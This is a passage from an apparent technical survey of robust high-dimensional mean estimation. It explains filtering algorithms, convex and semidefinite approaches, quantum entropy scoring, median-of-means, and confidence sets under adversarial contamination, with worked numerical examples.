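4. Otherwise, score each point x by (v·(x − mean))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Keep the εn highest scores and set the rest to zero.
6. Delete each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Then go back to step 2.

Each round removes the point with the highest score, so the filter stops after at most n rounds. When it stops, the certificate lemma with λ = 8δ²/ε limits the error to order δ, provided the filter hasn't deleted too many inliers.

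In the running example, the sample mean is at 1 along v and the outliers are at 20, so each outlier scores about 19² = 361. The inliers score about 2 on average, half from their own variance and half from the displacement of the mean. The outliers have the 500 highest scores, and because those scores are equal, step 6 deletes every outlier in one round. The remaining 9,500 points have a top eigenvalue of about 1.45, and their mean is off by about 0.2, which is just sampling error.

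The constant 8 in step 3 makes the proof work, but it is too lenient for a sample this small. Even with δ = 0.2, the threshold would be 7.4, so outliers at distance 10 would get through and shift the mean by 0.5. A threshold of 1.5 would catch them.

### Why the filter deletes at least as many outliers as inliers

An outlier can lie among genuine points, so a filter that never deletes an inlier must leave some harmful outliers in place. Diakonikolas and Kane describe earlier work on learning to classify maliciously corrupted data that used a filter to remove outliers along the top eigenvector. That filter deleted only outliers, and the method's error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. The newer filters can delete some inliers, as long as they delete at least as many outliers on average.

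Suppose the top eigenvalue is 1 + λ, with λ greater than 8δ²/ε. The scores in step 4 add up to n(1 + λ), by the definition of variance. The variance condition limits the inliers' total to roughly n, so most of the excess nλ comes from the outliers. An exact calculation shows that the outliers' scores total at least ⅔nλ.

Step 5 keeps the εn highest scores. There are at most εn outliers, so the kept scores total at least as much as the outliers' scores. The kept scores total at least ⅔nλ, which is more than (16/3)nδ²/ε.

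At most εn inliers keep their scores. By stability, deleting any εn inliers changes the inliers' total score by at most about 2nδ²/ε. So inliers account for at most about ⅜ of the total score after step 5, and still less than half when the smaller terms in the full calculation are included. Step 6 deletes points in proportion to their scores, so in expectation it deletes no more inliers than outliers. This method is called the universal filter because the argument relies only on the stability of the clean data.

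Step 5 is essential when the excess variance is small. With the outliers at distance 5, the scores in step 4 add up to about 11,300 for the outliers and 10,100 for the inliers. Each inlier scores little, but there are 9,500 of them, so without step 5 they would make up almost half of the expected deletions. If the outliers were slightly closer, inliers would make up most of the deletions. At distance 5, step 5 keeps only the outliers' scores, since hardly any inlier lies that far from the mean.

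The filter deletes at least as many outliers as inliers on average, but over many rounds it could by chance delete far more inliers than expected. We can bound this risk by tracking the number of outliers still in the data plus the number of inliers deleted so far. This count starts at no more than εn, or 500 in the example. Each deleted inlier raises it by one and each deleted outlier lowers it by one, so on average it never rises. Mathematicians call a random sequence with this property a supermartingale.

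The count behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with 500 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-three chance of ever holding 1,500. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 1,500 and end up with more than 500 on average, which is impossible in such a game. So with probability at least ⅔, the filter never deletes more than 3εn inliers.

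The adversary has already removed up to εn genuine points, so at least a 1 − 4ε fraction of the clean sample remains. The theorem in the textbook chapter therefore requires the clean sample to be (4ε, δ)-stable and ε to be below 1/12.

A success probability of ⅔ is low, but if the filter keeps or deletes each point independently, the chance of losing more than 3εn inliers shrinks exponentially as εn grows. The filter can instead draw one random number between zero and the highest score and delete every point whose score is at least that number. Each point then has the same chance of deletion as before, but many points are deleted together, so the outcome varies more from run to run.

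The filter can also avoid randomness by giving each point a weight and multiplying that weight by 1 − p, instead of deleting the point with probability p. In every round, the outliers lose at least as much total weight as the inliers. The outliers start with a total weight of at most ε, so the inliers lose at most ε over all rounds.

### A fixed threshold for Gaussian data

If the clean data are Gaussian, a filter can use the known shape of the bell curve to choose which points to delete, instead of deleting at random. Along any direction, the share of genuine points more than 2t + 2 from the true mean should be at most e^(−t²/2). The filter looks for a value of t at which the share of all points beyond that distance is more than four times this bound. It then deletes every point beyond that distance, and fewer than a third of the deleted points can be genuine.

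The true mean is unknown, so the algorithm measures distances from the sample mean and adds a margin of order √(ελ) for the error. In the running example this margin is about 1. At t = 3, by the formula, at most 1.1% of the inliers are more than 2 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 from the sample mean. In the data, 5% of the points are beyond 9, which is more than four times 1.1%, so the filter deletes these points, all of which are outliers.

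A suitable t always exists when the variance is too large. If the fraction of points beyond each distance were at most four times the allowed tail, the squared distances of the outliers would average at most about log(1/ε). The outliers would then add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance, too little to trigger the filter.

A sample would need exponentially many points to satisfy this tail bound in every direction. For example, along the direction from the mean to one particular genuine point, that point lies about 20 away. It makes up one ten-thousandth of the sample, but the bound allows a share of only about 10⁻¹⁸ at that distance. Allowing a small additional share of points at every distance solves this problem, because a sample of polynomial size satisfies the looser bound.

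The original analysis of this filter required many more points than necessary. In a follow-up paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues relaxed the condition on the inliers and showed that about d/ε² points are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also extended the filter to data with bounded covariance by choosing its threshold at random, favoring high values. With a fixed threshold, the filter does not seem to reach the optimal error of √ε on such data. The textbook chapter gives its error as √(ε log(d/ε)), which again depends on the dimension.

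### Weights and convex programming

The other algorithm in the 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues searches directly for weights for which the weighted covariance of the data has no large eigenvalue. The weights must add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so at least (1 − ε)n points get some weight and the outliers get at most ε/(1 − ε) of the total. Such weights exist, since equal weights on the surviving inliers meet these requirements. The certificate lemma also holds for weighted data, so any such weights give an accurate mean, even if some of the weight falls on outliers.

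If the true mean μ were known, the search would be a convex program, which is an optimisation problem where the average of any two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Fast general methods exist for solving such problems. If two sets of weights each keep the weighted average of squared distances from a fixed point below some limit, so does the average of the two sets. This can fail for the variance around the weighted mean, because that mean moves when the weights change. For example, with data at 0 and 10, putting all the weight on either value gives a variance of 0, but splitting it equally gives 25.

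The algorithm gets around this by holding the mean fixed during each step. Suppose the current weights have weighted mean m and variance 1 + λ along the top eigenvector v, and that this variance is too large. For any weights w′, define L(w′) as the weighted average of (v·(x − m))², with m fixed. For the current weights, L equals 1 + λ. For equal weights on the surviving inliers, L is their variance along v, which is at most 1 + δ²/ε, plus the squared distance along v between their mean and m. The certificate lemma limits that squared distance to order ελ. The total is less than 1 + λ, so L separates the current weights from the good ones without the algorithm having to identify the good ones.

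This is all the ellipsoid method needs. The method keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that is certain to contain the good weights. It tests the weights at the centre, and if they fail, it uses L to decide which half of the ellipsoid to discard. It then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. After polynomially many rounds the ellipsoid would be too small to contain the good weights and their close neighbours, so the search must succeed before then.

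The ellipsoid method works for any stable data and uses no randomness, but it is slow. In the running example, the ellipsoid has 10,000 dimensions, one for each data point. The method's advantage in 2016 was that it needed fewer samples than the filter, but the later analysis of the filter removed that advantage.

Later research has shown that much simpler ways of adjusting the weights also work. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) analysed methods that compute one top eigenvector per step and shift weight away from points that lie far out along it. The excess variance around the true mean is a convex function of the weights, but the algorithm cannot compute it. It can compute the excess variance around the weighted mean, and they proved that reducing this also makes progress on reducing the excess variance around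 the true mean, up to a small error. The result holds as long as the share of weight the method may remove, which has to be slightly larger than ε, is below 1/3.

The limit is 1/3 because the cap on the weights allows the outliers to hold up to ε/(1 − ε) of the total, which is more than ½ when ε is above 1/3. If the outliers are close together and hold a majority of the weight, moving a little weight from them to the inliers increases the variance, so a method that reduces the variance in small steps can get stuck. This limit applies to one type of method, and the textbook chapter includes, as an exercise, a more careful filter that works for any ε below ½ when the data are Gaussian with identity covariance.

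### Halving the dimension

The top eigenvector doesn't always point in the direction in which the mean has shifted, and Lai and colleagues began with this problem. In the running example, the adversary could put 25 outliers at distance 20 on one side of the mean and 25 at the same distance on the opposite side. Their effects on the mean cancel out, but they add 2 to the variance along their line. The other 450 outliers go to a single point at distance 5 in a perpendicular direction, where they shift the mean by 0.225 and add only about 1.1 to the variance. The top eigenvector then points along the line of the first 50 outliers. The filter solves this problem by repetition, deleting those 50 and finding the other outliers in a later round.

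Instead of looking for the harmful direction, Lai and colleagues identify directions that must be safe. Their algorithm for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction works as follows:

1. Reduce the influence of distant points by giving each point a weight that falls with its distance from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the weighted covariance, and split the space into the half with the largest variances and the half with the smallest.
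3. In the half with the smallest variances, use the sample mean.
4. Project the original data onto the other half and start again from step 1. When only one dimension is left, use the median.

The coordinate-wise median can be off by ε√d, but this is small compared with √d, the typical distance of a genuine point from the true mean, so the median is accurate enough to use as the centre in step 1.

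The sample mean is accurate in step 3 because the outliers can add only a limited amount of variance in total. After step 1, an outlier has no more influence than a point at a distance of order √d. If that distance is 20 in the example, the 500 outliers add at most 0.05 × 400 = 20 to the sum of the variances in all 400 directions. Fewer than 200 directions can therefore gain more than 0.1, so in the half with the smallest variances, the outliers add at most 0.1 to any direction. With λ = 0.1, the term √(ελ) is 0.07. The same calculation in d dimensions gives λ of order ε, and so an error of order ε in that half of the space.

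It takes nine halvings to get from 400 dimensions to one. Each leaves an error of order ε, and the errors lie in perpendicular parts of the space, so the total error is about √9 = 3 times the error from one halving. In d dimensions there are about log₂ d halvings, so the final error is of order ε√log d. Unlike the filter's error, it grows with the dimension, but slowly. For a million dimensions, the factor √(log₂ d) is about 4.5, compared with 1,000 for the geometric median's factor of √d. For data with bounded fourth moments, Lai and colleagues replace the weights in step 1 with a ball that contains most of the points, and the error becomes ε^(3/4)√log d when the variance is the same in every direction.

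A later algorithm that Diakonikolas and Kane describe combines splitting with filtering to remove the factor √log(1/ε) from the filter's error on Gaussian data. It filters while many directions have a variance noticeably above 1. Once only a few such directions remain, it searches those exhaustively and uses the sample mean in all the others. The search is feasible because its running time is exponential only in the number of directions searched. Under Huber contamination, the algorithm's error is of order ε, the best that any estimator can guarantee.

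## How fast are the algorithms, and how do they perform on data?

Computing the plain mean of n points with d coordinates takes about nd additions. A robust algorithm that reads all the data cannot be much faster, so researchers call an algorithm nearly linear if its running time is nd times logarithmic factors. A single round of the filter meets this standard because it finds the top eigenvector in a few passes over the data, but an adversary can force the filter to run many rounds.

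### Why the filter can need many rounds

In the running example of 10,000 points in 400 dimensions, the filter removed all 500 outliers in one round because they lay in the same direction. Suppose the adversary instead splits them into ten groups of 50, each at distance 20 from the mean in one of ten perpendicular directions. Each group raises the variance in its own direction from about 1 to about 3. But an outlier looks ordinary along the other nine directions, so the filter removes about one group per round and takes about ten rounds.

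In higher dimensions the adversary can use more directions. Outliers at distance √d add a total of εd to the variances, enough to raise the variance by 2 in each of εd/2 directions. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is 250 directions. At ten billion operations per second, one pass through 4 million points of this dimension takes 4 seconds. If a round needs 30 passes, it takes two minutes, and 250 rounds, one per direction, take more than eight hours. For a fixed ε, the number of rounds can grow in proportion to d, so the worst-case running time is of order nd².

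### Guessing the mean and improving the guess

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) gave the first algorithm that avoids the extra factor of d when ε is fixed. The search for good weights would be convex if the true mean μ were known, so the algorithm uses a guess ν instead. It then looks for weights, capped as in the 2016 convex program, that minimise the largest weighted average of squared distances from ν along any direction. This is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix.

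For clean data with identity covariance, the average squared distance from ν along a direction v is 1 + (v·(ν − μ))². If ν is close to μ, the program finds weights that keep the weighted average near 1 even in the worst direction, and the weighted mean is then more accurate than ν. If ν is far from μ, no permitted weights can achieve this, because most of the weight must stay on inliers, which are centred far from ν.

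In that case the algorithm uses the program's dual, a companion problem whose solution proves how small the program's value can be. The dual solution is a set of weights on directions that keep the average squared distance large however the points are weighted. The algorithm uses these weights to find roughly where μ lies relative to ν, then moves the guess to shrink its distance from μ by a constant factor. If each step halves the distance, a distance of 5 falls below 0.09 after six steps. The number of steps does not depend on how many directions the outliers occupy.

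The error is of the same order as the filter's, but the running time includes a power of 1/ε. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives it as 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.05 this factor is 64 million, so if constants are ignored, the bound is better than the filter's nd² only in more than 64 million dimensions.

### Scoring points in many directions at once

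Dong and colleagues removed the dependence on ε with a new way to score outliers. Instead of using only the top eigenvector, as the filter does, they average a point's squared distances from the mean along all the eigenvectors, giving an eigenvector with variance λ a weight proportional to e^(αλ). In matrix form, the score of a point x is

(x − m)ᵀU(x − m), where U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ).

Here m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the corrupted data, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The matrix U maximises the sum of two terms. The first is α times the average variance over the chosen directions, and the second is the quantum entropy, which is larger when the weight is spread over more directions.

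The number α sets how the score weights different directions. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, so the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the filter's. The table shows approximate scores for the ten groups of outliers, ignoring sampling noise.

| Score | Group along the top eigenvector | Other nine groups | Average inlier |
|---|---|---|---|
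| Distance only (α = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top eigenvector only | 396 | 0 | 1 |
| Quantum entropy, α = 4 | 39 | 39 | 1 |

Distance alone does not separate outliers from inliers, and the top eigenvector reveals only one group of outliers. With α = 4, all ten groups are distinguishable from the inliers in the same round.

Calculating the matrix exponential exactly would be slow, but the algorithm needs only approximate scores. Dong and colleagues compute scores within 1% of the exact values in nearly linear time, using a series expansion and random projections that roughly preserve lengths. Their full algorithm is more complicated than scoring and deleting points, because some rounds use scores based on weights from earlier rounds. It runs in nearly linear time for every ε, and the error due to corruption is of the optimal order both for data with bounded covariance and for sub-Gaussian data with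 identity covariance.

Jules Depersin and Guillaume Lecué independently reached nearly linear time for data with bounded covariance. Their algorithm averages the points in blocks, then solves semidefinite programs similar to those of Cheng and colleagues on the block averages. Because of the averaging, the chance of a large error falls as quickly as it would for the mean of clean Gaussian data, even if the real data have much heavier tails. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues lacks this property, but it has a smaller error on sub-Gaussian data. It was also easier to put into practice, because Depersin and Lecué's algorithm needs fast solvers for semidefinite programs, which existed mainly in theory. Dong and colleagues ran their scoring method on data with 1,024 dimensions without special optimisation, and on 8,192 dimensions with the fast approximation. The method did especially well when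 the inliers varied about equally in every direction and there were several kinds of outlier.

### Minimising the top eigenvalue

Many of these methods can be seen as trying to choose weights, with the same cap, that minimize the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance. Improving the weights in small steps could end at a stationary point, where no small change helps, even though much better weights exist.

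Oliveira and colleagues credit a later paper by Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi with proving that stationary points nevertheless give accurate estimates of the mean. Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Jacob Steinhardt simplified the proof and found that it works only for ε below 1/3. Above that, a stationary point can be arbitrarily far from the best solution.

Two inequalities also give the limit of 1/3, at which the outliers can hold half the weight. Suppose the inliers have variance 1 in every direction, the weighted mean is a distance D from the true mean, and the top eigenvalue is 1 + λ. The outliers hold at most a share q = ε/(1 − ε) of the weight, so their average distance from the true mean must be at least D/q. Leaving out smaller terms, the gap between the outliers and the inliers adds at least q(1 − q)(D/q)² = (1/q − 1)D² to the variance. For ε = 0.05, this gives λ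 ≥ 18D².

At a stationary point, moving weight towards the inliers does not reduce the variance along the top eigenvector. The inliers' average squared distance from the weighted mean in that direction is therefore at least 1 + λ. It is also at most 1 + D², so λ ≤ D². For ε = 0.05, this is compatible with the lower bound on λ only if D is close to zero. At ε = 1/3, the lower bound becomes λ ≥ D², which no longer conflicts with λ ≤ D². At ε = 0.4, it is λ ≥ D²/2, so D can be any size.

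Oliveira and colleagues add rates of convergence for four methods of this type. For three of them, the part of the error caused by stopping early falls in proportion to T^(−1/4) after T steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. Their new method, mean-induced mirror descent, measures the size of a step by how far it moves the weighted mean. With this method, the same part of the error falls in proportion to T^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many steps. But each step takes more computation, and tuning the method requires a bound on the variance of the clean data.

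The other three methods do not need that bound, and none of the four requires knowing how many moments of the clean distribution are bounded. If the covariance is known or is the same in every direction, they automatically reach the best error possible for the data's tails. The user must still supply a limit on the number of outliers, which the theory sets slightly above ε times the number of points to leave a margin. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.05, a 10% margin and a 1% chance of failure give a limit of 556 rather than 500. Very distant outliers slow the methods down but do not change the final accuracy.

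Their simulations agree with the threshold. They drew 500 Gaussian points in 5 or 10 dimensions and moved a share ε of them to a single point at distance 3 from the mean. All four methods came close to the mean of the remaining clean points for ε up to 0.3, and all broke down between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.45 and above, the means were badly wrong, even though the weighted data had a smaller top eigenvalue than the clean data. Outliers that all sit at one point have no variance among themselves, so giving them most of the weight can reduce the top eigenvalue.

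The simulations also show that the step sizes used in the proofs can be too small. With those step sizes, three of the methods were still far from converging after 1,000 steps. They did much better with larger initial steps that were halved every 100 steps, but the theorems do not cover this schedule.

### Gaussian data with planted noise

The filter had a similar problem when Diakonikolas and colleagues first tested it in 2017. A literal implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases, because the constants from the proofs made its thresholds too lenient. They changed it to search for a threshold that removes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points, which greatly improved its accuracy. They also measured distances from the median of the projected data instead of the mean, because the outliers may already have moved the mean.

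The experiments on estimating the mean used between 100 and 400 dimensions, 1,000 points per dimension and ε = 0.1. The inliers came from a Gaussian with identity covariance and a mean of 1 in every coordinate. Half of the outliers had each coordinate set to 0 or 1 at random. The other half were zero except that the first coordinate could be 12 and the second could be −2. In 400 dimensions, about three-quarters of all the outliers are no farther from the true mean than a typical inlier, yet together the outliers shift the sample mean by about 1.5.

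In the comparison, error grew with the dimension for the sample mean, simple pruning of distant points, the geometric median, and RANSAC, which fits many small random subsets and keeps the best fit. The halving algorithm of Lai and colleagues did much better, and the filter did best, with almost the same error as the mean of the inliers alone. Other kinds of noise gave the same pattern.

A version of the filter that estimates covariance matrices also had an error close to that of an estimate from the clean sample. In tests with up to 100 dimensions and ε = 0.05, corruption added an error of order 10⁻⁴ in the higher dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for Lai and colleagues' corresponding algorithm. Memory limited the size of these tests because both algorithms use fourth moments of the data.

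The filter's inventors obtained these results themselves. They tuned the filter, gave it the true ε and used far more points than dimensions. The results are good evidence that the large constants in the theorems are not inevitable, but weaker evidence of how the filter performs on data that fit the assumptions less well.

### The genetic map of Europe

The same paper tested the covariance filter on real genetic data. A well-known 2008 study by John Novembre and colleagues had analysed the genomes of 1,387 Europeans with principal component analysis, which projects data onto the directions of largest variance. A plot of each person's position along the top two directions, coloured by country, resembled a map of Europe.

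Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of these data, rotated it at random and added artificial points. The added points changed the top two directions, which made the map disappear. Pruning distant points, RANSAC and several existing methods for robust principal component analysis all failed to recover it. Some of those existing methods were too slow for the full dataset and had to run on a subsample. Only the filter and, with more distortion, the algorithm of Lai and colleagues recovered a recognisable map.

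The researchers judged the maps by eye because the true covariance is unknown. The filter removed most of the artificial points, but it also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey. An algorithm that looks for small groups far from the majority can mistake a small population for a set of false records.

### Fewer points than dimensions

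*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compares about a dozen estimators on datasets with fewer points than dimensions, or not many more. Such datasets are common in practice, but the theorems barely cover them. When the number of points equals the number of dimensions, sampling error alone is about one standard deviation.

The filter's stopping rule fails when there are only as many points as dimensions. The standard code stops when the top eigenvalue is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.45 for ε = 0.05. Clean Gaussian data of this size have a top eigenvalue of about 4, so the filter keeps deleting genuine points. Anderson and Phillips corrected this by adding a √(d/n) term to the threshold, where n is the number of points and d is the dimension. The term is negligible in experiments like those of 2017, where n was 1,000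 times d.

With this correction, several robust methods beat the sample mean on corrupted Gaussian data with known covariance. Quantum entropy scoring was consistently the most accurate, and it often did as well as the mean of the inliers, even with very few points. Its results barely changed for α between 0.5 and 200, so it needed little tuning. On clean data, no method improved much on the sample mean.

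The advantage of quantum entropy scoring depended on the inliers being reasonably close to Gaussian. Anderson and Phillips also tested the methods on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language and image models use to represent words, texts or pictures. Embeddings need not follow a Gaussian, and their mean was harder to estimate, but the corrected methods could still improve substantially on the sample mean. When the adversary deleted genuine points instead of adding false ones, no method had a clear advantage, and the deletion caused a persistent error that was hard for any of them to avoid.

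## What must be known about the clean data for the guarantees to hold?

The filter can reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε) only if the user supplies the inliers' variance in every direction, the rate at which their tails fall off, and an upper limit on ε. Users rarely know all three, and the error guarantee weakens much more without some of them than without others.

### Unknown covariance

Suppose the user knows only that the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction. An adversary controls a fraction ε = 0.04 of the data and puts all its outliers at distance 5 from the mean, in a direction v along which the inliers have variance only 0.01. The outliers shift the mean by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, which is √ε. They raise the variance along v to 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.96 × 5² ≈ 0.97, which is still below 1, so the filter removes nothing and returns the shifted mean.

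A user who knew the covariance would first rescale the data to give the inliers variance 1 in every direction. The variance along v would then be about 97, and the filter would remove the outliers at once.

According to Oliveira and colleagues, an unknown covariance in general adds an error of order √(ε‖Σ‖) to filters and similar reweighting methods, where ‖Σ‖ is the top eigenvalue of the clean covariance. This extra error disappears if the variance is the same in every direction, and a rough guess at the covariance reduces it to order √(ετ), where τ is the gap between the guess's largest and smallest error over all directions. If the guess is within 0.05 of the true variance in every direction, τ is at most 0.1, and the extra error in the example falls from 0.2 to about 0.06.

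For Gaussian data, an algorithm can first estimate the covariance from the same corrupted sample. Other sub-Gaussian data are harder. Until 2024, the best error that any fast algorithm guaranteed for all sub-Gaussian data was √ε, the same as for data known only to have a bounded covariance. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) showed that sum-of-squares methods, which use higher moments, can do better on all sub-Gaussian data, but these methods need many more samples.

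An error of 0.2 is two standard deviations of the inliers along v. If the error in each direction is measured in that direction's standard deviations, the guarantee depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) derives a bound of order √(εκ) for the nearly linear-time algorithm of Dong and colleagues. Here κ is 100, so the bound is √(0.04 × 100) = 2, which matches the example. The bound grows without limit as the smallest variance approaches zero.

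The upper limit on the variance, σ², matters less. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) describes a version of the filter that has no eigenvalue threshold and reduces weights until it has removed slightly more than 2ε of the total. By then the remaining outliers have little effect, and the inliers have lost so little weight that stability keeps their weighted mean accurate. The error is of the same order as if σ were known.

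That version needs ε instead, and any method needs at least one of ε and σ to guarantee an error proportional to σ√ε. Suppose an unlimited sample has 96% of its points at 0 and 4% at 5. If all the data are clean, ε is zero and the mean is 0.2. If the points at 5 are outliers, σ is zero and the mean of the inliers is 0. The guaranteed error is zero in both cases, so an estimator would have to return both 0.2 and 0 from the same data, which is impossible.

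### Heavy tails and the median of means

The median-of-means is a popular way to handle heavy tails in one dimension. It splits the data at random into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Averaging reduces the effect of extreme genuine values, and the median limits the influence of blocks that contain outliers.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 points are outliers, so ε = 0.01. If we split the data into 250 blocks of 40 points, the outliers can spoil at most 100 blocks. The median of the block averages then stays between the 10% and 90% quantiles that the averages would have had on clean data. Averaging 40 points divides the standard deviation by about 6.3, so if the averages are roughly Gaussian, both quantiles are within about 0.2 standard deviations of the true mean.

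de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, worked out the error against a strong adversary. With up to 2.5 blocks per outlier, as in the example, the error due to corruption is of order √ε whenever the variance is finite, which is optimal. The same number of blocks works when the variance is infinite. If the average of |x − μ|^(1+r) is finite for some r between 0 and 1, the error is of order ε^(r/(1+r)), again the best possible. Both results hold for ε up to 0.4. Catoni's M-estimator, which is also optimal for such data, tolerates less corruption as the tails get heavier, with a limit of 0.26 at r = 0.5 and 0.16 at r = 0.1.

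This protection makes the estimate less accurate than it could be when the data are well behaved. With blocks this large, the error is of order √ε even for Gaussian data. Smaller blocks help up to a point. If each block has m points, outliers can spoil a share εm of the blocks, which moves the median by about εm standard deviations of a block average, or ε√m standard deviations of the data. But averages over smaller blocks keep more of the data's skew, which makes their median differ from their mean by an amount of order 1/m. The two errors balance when m is about ε^(−2/3), and each is then of order ε^(2/3).

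| Clean data | Points per block | Error of median-of-means | At ε = 0.01 | Best possible at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite variance, r = 0.5 | order 1/ε | ε^(1/3) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Finite variance | order 1/ε | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sub-Gaussian, possibly skewed | order ε^(−2/3) | ε^(2/3) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Symmetric, such as Gaussian | any fixed number | ε | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The table omits constant factors. Errors are in standard deviations, except in the first row, where the standard deviation is infinite and the unit comes from the (1+r)-th moment. The last row requires enough data near the centre, but it also covers some heavy-tailed distributions, such as Student's t. In that case, each block can be a single point, which makes the estimator the ordinary median. For skewed data with light tails, the trimmed mean is more accurate than median-of-means with any block size,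 and it doesn't need to be adjusted to the distribution.

### Unknown corruption fraction

The median can be computed without knowing ε, the fraction of points that are corrupted, yet its error on Gaussian data is proportional to ε. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* that fast algorithms can also work without knowing ε, in any dimension, when the data are Gaussian with identity covariance. These algorithms reach the optimal error, which is of order √(d/n) + ε. However, because the error depends on ε, a user who doesn't know ε still doesn't know how large the error is.

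A confidence set is a region computed from the data that contains the true mean with, say, 95% probability. It is honest if this holds whatever the outliers are. When the fraction of outliers ε is known, a ball of radius proportional to √(d/n) + ε around an accurate estimate is an honest confidence set. When ε is unknown, the set must be large enough to allow for outliers that may not be there.

Suppose a user has a million readings from a standard Gaussian, all genuine, but knows only that ε is at most 5%. The user cannot rule out that the true mean is 0.017 and that 5% of the readings are outliers hiding it. At every value below about 3, 0.95 times the density of the same Gaussian shifted to 0.017 is less than the density of the standard Gaussian. An adversary could make up the difference with outliers, so that the data in this range look almost exactly like clean data with mean 0. Above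 3 there would be about six extra readings among some 1,300, far too few to notice.

An honest interval must therefore usually include 0.017, and by symmetry −0.017, even though the data are clean. If the user knew the data were clean, a million readings would give an interval of only about ±0.002, and four times as many would halve it. Without that knowledge, to rule out a mean half as far from zero as 0.017, the user would have to examine readings beyond 6, where only one genuine reading in a billion lies.

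Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the smallest possible diameter is of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε),

provided that ε is at most 5% and the chance of missing the true mean is fixed. The first term reflects how far into the tails a sample of n points reaches. The second reflects the real outliers, which can obscure any part of the tails that contains less than a share ε of the data.

Their method constructs the set by examining tail quantiles in every direction, which takes exponential time, and they give evidence that fast methods need far more data. Even in one dimension, where speed is not a problem, the gain is theoretical for now. A user who assumes the worst case of 5% corruption can report the median ±0.066, plus a small allowance for sampling error. With a million readings, the explicit adaptive interval that the new method extends is several times wider than this.

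Restricting the distribution of the outliers reduces the number of points needed. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with a model in which each outlier is a Gaussian reading around some other centre. For clean one-dimensional data, the shortest honest interval in that model has length of order n^(−1/4). Matching the length of the usual interval from n points therefore takes about n² points, instead of a number exponential in n.

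### An adversary that can only hide data

Patients who tolerate a treatment badly are more likely to leave a clinical trial, so their results go missing for reasons related to the results. Realizable contamination, a model that Ma, Verchand and others proposed in 2024, describes such cases. The adversary can hide points but cannot add or alter them. For each possible value, it chooses a probability between 0 and ε that the statistician sees a blank in place of a point with that value.

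This adversary leaves at least a share 1 − ε of the points at every value, whereas the subtractive adversary can delete an entire tail. Consistent estimation is therefore possible again, meaning that the error falls to zero as the sample grows. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, emphasise that consistency is possible even when ε is above ½, whereas under Huber contamination it is impossible for any fixed ε above zero.

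The reason again lies in the tails. For two standard Gaussians with means 0 and δ, the ratio of the densities at x is e^(δx − δ²/2), which grows without limit as x increases. Hiding points leaves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the density at any value. The adversary can therefore make one Gaussian look like the other only up to about x = log(1/(1 − ε))/δ, and it cannot add outliers to fill the tail beyond that point.

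With ε = ½ and δ = 0.25, this limit is about 2.8, and roughly one genuine point in 400 lies above it. Halving δ to 0.125 raises the limit to about 5.5, and only one genuine point in 50 million lies above that. Halving the error can therefore increase the required sample from a modest size to an impractically large one.

*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for a fixed ε, an error of ρ requires roughly d·e^(1/ρ²) points. It also gives evidence that fast algorithms need roughly d^(1/ρ²). For d = 100 coordinates and ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants, including those in the exponents, these formulas give about 5,500 points with unlimited computing time and 100 million for fast algorithms.

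The user can see which points are missing, which helps when ε is unknown. Ma and colleagues show that if no readings are missing, an honest confidence interval for the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for data known to be clean. If a fixed share is missing by chance but the user can't rule out an adversary, the interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/√log n. If the standard deviation is also unknown, the interval does not shrink towards zero.

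### Can corrupted data confirm the assumptions?

Users would avoid much of this penalty if they could check that data went missing by chance. Verchand and colleagues point out that the usual assumptions of this kind cannot be tested without the missing values. Similarly, corrupted data can sometimes refute the filter's assumptions, but a filter that stops normally does not confirm them. For example, if the filter has removed far more points than its theorem allows and the top eigenvalue is still too large, then either ε was too small or, barring bad luck, the clean data were not stable.

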